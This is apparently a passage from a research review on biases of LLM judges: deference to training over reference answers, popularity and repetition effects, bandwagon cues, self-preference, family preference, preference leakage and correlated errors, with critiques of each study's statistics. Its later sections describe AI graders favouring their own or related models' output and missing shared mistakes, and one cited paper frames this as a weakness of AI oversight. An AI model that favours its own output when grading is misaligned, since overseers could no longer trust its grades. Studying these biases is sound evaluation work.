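An accuracy near 50% can come from opposite mistakes. With a swapped reference, a judge can reject the answer that matches it, or accept the original correct answer, which doesn't match it. The table separates these mistakes for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. ("Think" marks a version of the model that reasons at length before answering.)

| Judge | Accepts the matching answer (should be 100%) | Accepts the original correct answer (should be 0%) |
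|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 94.4% | 25.4% |

GPT-4o rejected almost every answer, as if it accepted only those that agreed with both the reference and what it had learned in training. If it had simply replaced the reference with what it had learned, it would have accepted the original correct answer most of the time. Qwen-3-4B-think made the opposite mistake, accepting most answers that agreed with either the reference or what it had learned.

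Qwen-3-4B accepted far more of the matching answers with reasoning than without it. The version without reasoning rejected four in five of them, while the version with reasoning accepted nine in ten. The gap changed little, from 44 points without reasoning to 40 with it. For Qwen-3-30B, reasoning reduced the gap from 49.3 points to 13.8.

Suppose an examiner updates an answer key after a discovery. A judge like GPT-4o would falsely reject the new answer. A judge like Qwen-3-4B-think would usually accept it, but would usually accept the outdated answer too, so the new answer would usually earn no more credit than the old one.

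### Knowledge or fame?

Lee and colleagues made three further comparisons to find out why judges reject the swapped references. In one, they used only questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap nearly disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that a judge can follow a reference well as long as it doesn't contradict the model's stored knowledge.

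This support is weaker than it seems. On these questions, it is the original reference that contradicts the judge. If any contradiction were enough to lower the judge's accuracy, accuracy would have been lower with the original reference than with the new one, making the gap negative. Instead, the gap stayed near zero. One possible reason is that judges' beliefs are weak on questions they get "wrong". Another is that some disagreements were only about wording. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism".

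The FreshQA labels are better evidence that the strength of a model's belief matters. The gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that have long been stable. A model has less reason to trust its memory of a fact that changes often. This is a problem for new discoveries, because the most surprising ones overturn facts that seemed settled.

The third comparison varied the fame of the wrong references, which were the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views and the 50 with the fewest. In one question, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man. In another, the little-known Jeong Ji-u was named as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. The gap was larger for famous names with every judge, whereas judges that favored fame for its own sake should have accepted names like Johnson's more readily. A model has probably learned a lot about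 Johnson, including which films he was in, and very little about Jeong, so it has more grounds for rejecting an answer with a famous name.

This test varied how famous the names in the claims were, not how well known the claims themselves were. "Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man" contains a famous name, but hardly anyone has ever claimed it. Testing well-known claims directly would require pairs of claims that are equally true and equally plausible to the judge, with one appearing far more often in public text. Such pairs are hard to construct because repetition in training text is one of the main things that make a claim plausible to a model.

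### False answers in place of new truths

The swapped answers are all false, so they are an imperfect substitute for new correct claims. A judge that rejects Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is disobeying its instructions, but it isn't failing to recognize a truth. A real discovery is usually more plausible than a random swap, and it comes with evidence that a judge can weigh. It also often lacks a reference answer, because nobody has written one yet.

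The plausible swaps are somewhat closer to real discoveries than the random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the matching answers after a plausible swap and GPT-5 accepted 99.8%, while GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% after a random swap. So judges should accept new, correct claims that sound reasonable more often than the random-swap results suggest, at least when the reference supports them.

The test represents one situation well, in which a judge is given a correct reference that contradicts its training. If an examiner gave the judge of 1982 the reference answer "a bacterium causes most ulcers", the judge would be in the same position as GPT-4o with a swapped reference. The 1982 judge's reference would be true, but the judge would have no way to detect that. If it behaved like GPT-4o, it would mark many answers that agreed with Marshall as wrong, even though the examiner had told it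 that Marshall was right.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

GPT-5's small gap suggests that the problem is disappearing, but results for its successor, GPT-5.2, are less reassuring. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified questions that a model answered the same way however they phrased them. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would be that the gravity of Mars caused them, and an absurd one would be that a dance party did.

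Six models answered multiple-choice questions about such passages. When the models were told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower on passages that absurdly contradicted its prior knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. This was the largest drop among the six models, and it looks like the stubbornness that Lee and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

But GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake of relying on the passage too much. When instructed to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an absurd one. So GPT-5.2 has trouble keeping its knowledge and the passage apart when the task requires it to use only one of them, rather than simply favoring what it already knows.

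Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of judging, using only GPT-4o and 50 examples. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The candidate answer was also yes, but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as the passage had. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That broke the rules of the test, though many people would want a grader to object. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be even more biased as judges, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 in that role.

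The two sets of results can be reconciled. They agree about GPT-4o, the only judge in both, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were given very different tasks. In the swapped-reference test, a candidate restates a short reference in one sentence, so a judge can succeed by checking whether the same name or number appears in both. Sun and colleagues included a similar task, where the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Contradictions made little difference on that task, but they did harm when the model had to understand the passage and draw conclusions from it.

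If this explanation is right, GPT-5 should follow a surprising reference when the answer is a name, but do worse when it has to compare a long argument with a long reference. Neither study tested that. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may also behave differently. Sun and colleagues built a separate set of questions for each model, so their comparisons between models are less exact.

### When every wrong answer is famous

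The clearest claim that models favor options because they are well known comes from research on how models answer questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 22 open models and a few commercial and reasoning models. Picking one of four answers resembles what a judge does in a comparison, but these models were answering the questions rather than grading answers.

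For each question, GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers, and Abdallah and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to score each one's popularity from 0 to 1. They built several versions of the question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. The baseline version used three wrong answers chosen at random. The "popular trap" version used the three most popular wrong answers, all more popular than the right answer.

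Their most striking figure is a correlation of −0.89 between whether a model was right and how popular its chosen answer was. It comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model, on the popular trap. The design almost guarantees a strong negative correlation. Suppose the right answer always has a popularity of 0.1 and the wrong ones always have 0.9. The correlation is then exactly −1 for any model that gets some questions right and others wrong, even one that answers at random. In the reverse version, where the right answer is the most popular, the design favors a positive correlation for the same reason.

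Accuracy is more informative, because it doesn't fall automatically when the wrong answers are popular. The table gives the accuracy of seven models on questions from the MuSiQue dataset, which take several steps to answer. In the last column, each question has one very popular wrong answer and two moderately popular ones.

| Model | Random wrong answers | Popular trap | One very popular wrong answer |
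|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | not given |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | not given |

The popular trap did no harm to the four small models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy barely changed, and Gemma's rose by more than four points. All four did worse with one very popular wrong answer than with three. If fame alone caused their errors, three popular wrong answers should have lowered accuracy at least as much as one. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. This explanation is sensible, but it means the versions also differ in how well the wrong answers fit the question.

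The three larger models lost between 5.6 and 7.4 points on the popular trap. With 874 questions, these drops are unlikely to be chance, and they are the study's best evidence that famous wrong answers can mislead a model. But there is a problem with the figures for these models. In the trap, the right answer is always the least popular of the four. Claude chose it 58.7% of the time, so it could have chosen one of the two most popular answers no more than 41.3% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues report 50.5%. Either they defined this rate differently from how they describe it, or some of the numbers are wrong.

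To show that ignorance wasn't the cause, the researchers selected questions that a model had already answered correctly without seeing any options. On these, five small models scored only 52% in the popular trap. But the researchers give no score for the same questions with ordinary wrong answers, so it isn't clear that the popular ones caused the errors. Gemma's results suggest another cause. It scored 33.5% on the questions it had already answered correctly and 33.6% on the full set. The researchers recorded the most probable letter as the model's answer, and this method doesn't seem to have measured what Gemma knew.

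In another version, the right answer is "None of the above", and the wrong answers are one very popular name and two obscure ones. Popularity is again correlated with error by design, since "None of the above" counts as having a popularity of zero, but comparing only the three names avoids this problem because all of them are wrong. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or an average of about 27.5% each. The difference between 34% and 27.5% suggests a modest bias toward popular names, the kind that PopDebias, the paper's proposed correction, is designed to remove. The popular name might also have fitted the question better.

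### Repetition in training data

Page views are a rough substitute for how often a model has encountered a name in training. Repetition in training text changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later judgment the model makes. It can also teach the model false claims. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text.

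TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer with a popular misconception. The most truthful model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave an unhelpful but true answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This would make sense if the errors come from imitation, since a larger model learns its training text more thoroughly, including the misconceptions in it.

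Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, and they used what they learned to write the rest, so the 58% doesn't measure GPT-3's accuracy on questions in general.

These results are also dated. Models released soon afterward did better, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web, although the best still fell well short of the human. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen them in training, and a high score would no longer prove much. The results also don't show that larger models are still less truthful. The models that showed this pattern had mostly learned by imitating text, and Lin and colleagues expected other kinds of training to work better than increasing size alone. The swapped-reference results suggest that more recent judges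 often have the opposite problem, in that they have learned the accepted answer and favor it too strongly.

*TruthfulQA* also included an early LLM judge. Lin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labeled true or false. On answers from models that weren't in its training data, the judge agreed with human graders 90% to 96% of the time. GPT-3 often repeated common misconceptions when it answered the questions, but with the right training it could mark them as false. Studies of how models answer questions therefore may not show how well they judge answers. The judge's task was easier, though, because its training data covered the same questions.

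### Repetition in the prompt

A claim can also appear repeatedly in the text a judge reads before giving its verdict. This repetition doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation, but it could still put new claims at a disadvantage. For example, if a judge reads ten retrieved documents before grading a paper, an established claim may appear in nine of them and the new claim only in the paper.

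People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even without any evidence for it. Psychologists first demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977. The usual explanation is that repeated text is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can make a claim seem truer even when it contradicts what people know.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each rated 32 statements, such as "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature", for truth, interest, importance or mood. They then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. For a statement that would otherwise get a middling rating, having seen it before raised its truth rating on a six-point scale by 0.26 points for people and 0.54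 for GPT-3. Ratings of interest, importance and mood didn't rise.

The effect also disappeared, for both people and GPT-3, when they had rated the statement's truth when they first saw it. An LLM judge usually has to assess correctness from the start, so it may be closer to this condition than to the one that produced the effect.

Newer models don't all behave like GPT-3. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same 100 statements but had four small models play social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

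| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma responded to repetition as people do, with truth ratings rising more than the others. Qwen raised all four ratings, importance the most, as if repetition made a statement better in general, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly, and GPT-5-nano's showed no reliable change.

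Both research teams described the size of the effect with a straight line. For the seven-point scale, it is

change in rating = offset + tilt × (rating when new − 4)

The offset is the change for a statement with a middling rating of 4, and the tilt is how much that change differs for each extra point of initial rating. For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365 at the higher of two randomness settings. A statement that Gemma rated 2 when new would gain about 1.6 points from repetition, and one that it rated 6 would gain only about 0.14. Implausible statements gained the most, partly because high ratings have little room to rise.

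None of these models was acting as a judge, and all four are small. The other posts in the feeds also strongly affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation, whereas repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated together accounted for only 6.4%. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting repetition apart from the text around it.

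In a test closer to grading, Sun and colleagues gave models a passage that contradicted the models' beliefs, and either added an explanation of the contradiction or repeated the passage to about the same length. When the task was to rely on the passage, repeating it worked about as well as explaining the contradiction, and sometimes better. Repetition adds no evidence, so it should not sway a grader that weighs evidence properly. When two passages disagreed, the remaining errors tended to favor the answer that appeared more often.

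These experiments do not show why a judge prefers what it learned in training. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on the statements, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard experiment. Repetition in training and repetition in a prompt can also have opposite effects. A claim that is rare in training text can appear many times in a prompt, and a judge like Gemma might then overrate it.

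### What most people are said to believe

A prompt can also make an answer seem popular without repeating it, by stating that most people prefer it. Researchers call a judge's tendency to go along with such statements the bandwagon effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested it on seven LLM judges and on the eight typed decision models described earlier. They took 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and added a sentence claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question."

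Some judges change their verdicts when they see the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes to estimate how many verdicts per 100 changed because of the added sentence. For the five LLM judges from 2026, the number ranged from 1 (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 6 (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B). It was 15 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 3 for GPT-4o.

The typed decision models varied much more. Solar Decide changed 3 verdicts per 100 and Tev1 changed 4, but Jev changed 20, Perplexity Decider 26 and Clef 27. (Perplexity Decider is named after the company that makes it, not the measure.) Both Perplexity Decider and Clef are adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6 as an ordinary LLM judge. The difference could come from the adaptation, the request format or the lack of a written explanation, and the test can't separate these causes. Writing an explanation does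 give a judge a chance to dismiss the majority. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity doesn't measure accuracy and kept its verdict.

Larger claimed majorities had more influence. The typical typed decision model kept 87% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60%, and 80% when it was 90%. For the LLM judges from 2026, the share fell from 93% to 89%.

Giving some weight to a majority can be reasonable. The prompt included instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but it didn't mention other people's opinions. If a judge can't tell which answer is better, a true report that nine in ten people prefer one of them is useful information. The labels of better and worse came from public preference datasets, and some of the rejected answers may have been just as good as the preferred ones.

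In most of the bias tests, including this one, a misleading cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that the typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A majority is therefore most likely to sway a judge when the judge is unsure. Judges may often be unsure about new claims, which the majority will usually reject.

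## Do judges favor their own output and that of related models?

Developers often have one model write answers and the same model, or a close relative, grade them. Judges choose their own answers more often than they should, but much of this self-preference disappears when experimenters account for questions that the judge can't answer. What remains comes mostly from larger models. Judges also modestly favor answers from related models. For a new correct claim, a bigger problem may be that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

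### The original case

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote either. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

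GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to favor their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. Human readers also preferred GPT-4's summaries, but much less strongly than GPT-4 did, choosing them in 57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and 63% with Llama 2.

To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both did so more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, those that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same linear trend.

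This evidence for recognition is weaker than it looks, because training also made the models more confident in their choices, which would push both scores away from 50% together. In another test, the researchers swapped the authors' names on the summaries. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. So a judge can respond to a label, but this test doesn't show that it recognizes its own text without one.

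### A judge may be right, or guessing

A judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. Experimenters can check this on questions with known answers by counting only the cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right. But a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is correct. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, even if it doesn't favor itself.

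*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* offers a way to separate guessing from self-preference. It calls a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is better and illegitimate when it is worse. Each is an average probability of choosing the judge's own answer. If accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate preference − accuracy × (1 − legitimate preference)

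The first term is the share of cases in which the judge prefers its own bad answer, and the second is the share in which it doesn't prefer its own good answer. The two terms can cancel. A judge with an accuracy of 0.8, a legitimate preference of 0.85 and an illegitimate preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, even though it usually prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues studied illegitimate preference separately.

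For each question on which the judge's answer was worse, they looked for another model whose answer was also worse than the same competing answer. They put that model's answer in place of the judge's and asked the judge again. The measure of self-preference is

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the other model's worse answer)

On the MATH-500 set of math problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 32.9%, compared with 37.6% for other models' wrong answers. That difference of −4.7 points doesn't suggest self-preference. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 54.1% and 34.1%, a 20-point difference in favor of its own wrong answers.

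A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess is larger than chance would explain:

t = average excess / (standard deviation of the excess / √N), where N is the number of questions

Because both probabilities come from the same question, a hard question can't look like self-preference merely because it is hard.

### How much self-preference is left?

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. In the final version of the paper, they use their best-known figure, 89.6%, in two ways. In the introduction and conclusion, it is the share of measured self-preference that the judges' uncertainty explains, which leaves 10.4% unexplained. In the abstract, it refers instead to the results that remain significant.

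The paper's table of results supports the first meaning. Each row gives the relative drop in self-preference for one judge on one dataset, and the average drop is almost exactly 89.6% without the four rows on news summaries. But the drop varies widely. In some rows it exceeds 100% because the judge favored other models' wrong answers over its own, and these rows raise the average, offsetting others in which much of the effect remains. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B kept more than a third of its measured self-preference.

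The other headline figure, 51%, is the share of results that remain statistically significant (28 of 54 in the table). The figures below are the excess in percentage points for the eleven judges tested on MATH-500, MMLU and MBPP+ (a set of programming tasks). An asterisk marks a significant excess.

| Judge | MATH-500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8* | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3* | 6.6* |
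| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9* | 6.9* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* | 17.1* | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0* | 19.3* | 10.3* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.1 | 7.3* | 6.5* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3* | 9.0* |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4* |

Only Qwen2.5-72B has a significant excess on all three, and its MATH-500 result is based on just 20 questions. Larger models generally show more self-preference than smaller ones, but size doesn't fully explain it, since Gemma-2-9B had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

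This test removed much of the support for the original finding. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points. But the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A replacement could have been better than GPT-4's summary even if both were worse than the competing one, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

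Replacing the judge's answer with another model's also changes both who wrote the answer and, usually, what the answer is. A judge that solved a problem and got 7 will probably find 7 more plausible than another model's 12, whoever wrote the solution. To separate these effects, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three datasets in the table, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. These judges must have been responding to the wording or the reasoning as well as to the answer. The other eight judges showed no such preference.

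### Other ways to account for quality

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. One option is a gold judgment, a verdict from people or from models that aren't being tested. In one experiment that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the gold judgment was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Agreement between pairs of these models was 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method is cheap, but it misses any bias that the gold judges share with the tested judge.

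Another option is to compare only answers of about equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 requests. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models judged its own answers against equally good ones, and a win counted only if the model chose its own answer both when it appeared first and when it appeared second. They subtracted a baseline, calculated from pairs that other models had written, from this win rate.

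Eight models favored their own output, nine favored other models' output, and three had no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference (0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' output (−0.229).

Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove general preferences about style, although they say it does. It counts every pair twice, once from each answer's side, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and also writes the longest answers would always choose its own. Its baseline would be 0.5, and it would get a bias score of 0.5 without having any special preference for itself. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it prefers a style it doesn't write in. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the "unbiased" models, chose its own answer in both orders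 only 0.7% of the time, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Its score of zero isn't a sign of fairness, because it almost always changed its verdict with the order.

Statistical adjustment uses all the answers and estimates how much of a judge's score their quality explains. In a simplified form, the equation that Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted is

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

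Each judge has its own constant, so a judge that scores all answers generously doesn't appear biased toward its own. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the constant is zero, a judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer that people scored 0.5, and 0.65 to an answer of its own that people also scored 0.5.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded their own and each other's answers, and three trained people rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1, but the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

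The adjustment depends on accurate human ratings. When ratings are noisy, the equation underestimates how much quality matters, and γ can include some of a strong model's real advantage. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so many matches would be expected by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28.

These designs give different results about which models are biased, partly because they tested different models. In all of them, though, self-preference varies greatly between models, and some judges undervalue their own output. GPT-4's bias of 0.52 on chatbot conversations is therefore a poor guide to judges in general. The newest judges tested date from 2025.

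### Preference for relatives

Using a separate model as the judge prevents a model from grading its own answers, but the judge may still be related to the model that wrote them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference, the extra support a judge gives to models of its own family. They used four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no model judged its own answers.

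A simple measure of bias compares how often a judge supports its own family's answers with how often it supports other families' answers, but this mixes bias with quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 of the available support and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave 0.497 to Yi and 0.501 to the others. The Qwen judge therefore looks very biased and the Yi judge looks unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest.

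Awuni and colleagues instead compared the scores different judges gave the same model family's answers. The Qwen judge scored Qwen answers 0.076 higher than the other three judges' average of 0.544. The Yi judge also scored Yi answers 0.076 higher than the other judges' average of 0.421. The difference was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama, and the average across the four families was 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

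This lift remained after controls for answer length, measured quality and, on a smaller set of answers, human verdicts. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers switched order. Each reversal counted as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair, so the true lift may be larger.

The researchers also recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Belonging to the judge's family then multiplied an answer's odds by 1.12 instead of 1.35.

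Predictable wording may explain a good part of family preference, but not all of it, since the remaining effect was still significant. The 61% doesn't measure how much of the preference predictability causes, because training on similar data could separately make a related model's answer easier to predict and more likely to be preferred by the judge. Awuni and colleagues also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to do this but failed.

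### Preferences passed on through training

Models can also become related through training data. Developers often train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge may favor the student of a model it is related to.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three original models (the teachers) then judged the trained copies (the students). For a pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. For example, if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins against the other's student, each student wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other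 judge. The average is 50%, so the leakage score is 20%.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage is therefore not inevitable, and it may depend on how much the two teachers' styles differ. The table shows how the score for the GPT and Gemini pair changed with how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

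| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could barely recognize their own students' answers, picking them out of a pair with 30% to 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three kinds of students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did have a recognizable style. Judges could favor that style without being able to identify whose it was, which challenges the idea that self-preference requires self-recognition.

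In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT and Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had almost the same effect. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems. These results suggest that leakage depends mostly on how an answer is presented, although a new claim may still lose to an answer in the judge's preferred style.

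### Shared mistakes

Two models can resemble each other in what they believe, even if they write differently. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models will agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

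Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, by chance they will both be right on 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%. They will pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, or about 1.3% of all questions, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is about 0.28. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

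Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

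Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared mistakes could explain the result without any favoritism. Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept wrong answers that match its own mistakes, and similar models give more of those answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard. The more accurate two models were,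 the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, a judge from another company will offer less protection as models improve.

Part of the trend could have a more innocent explanation. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often choose the same one. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, two good models may both give the correct answer, and both studies would count that as a shared mistake. Such cases would make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models become more accurate.

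### When the judge would have answered differently

Kim and colleagues also simulated a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a stronger model gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks the extra 10 wrong because its own answers to them are wrong. Both models are wrong on the last 10 questions, and if they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge marks 6 of the stronger model's wrong answers correct. The stronger model's score is then 86 instead of 90, only 4 points too low, although the judge rejected every correct answer that it didn't already have.

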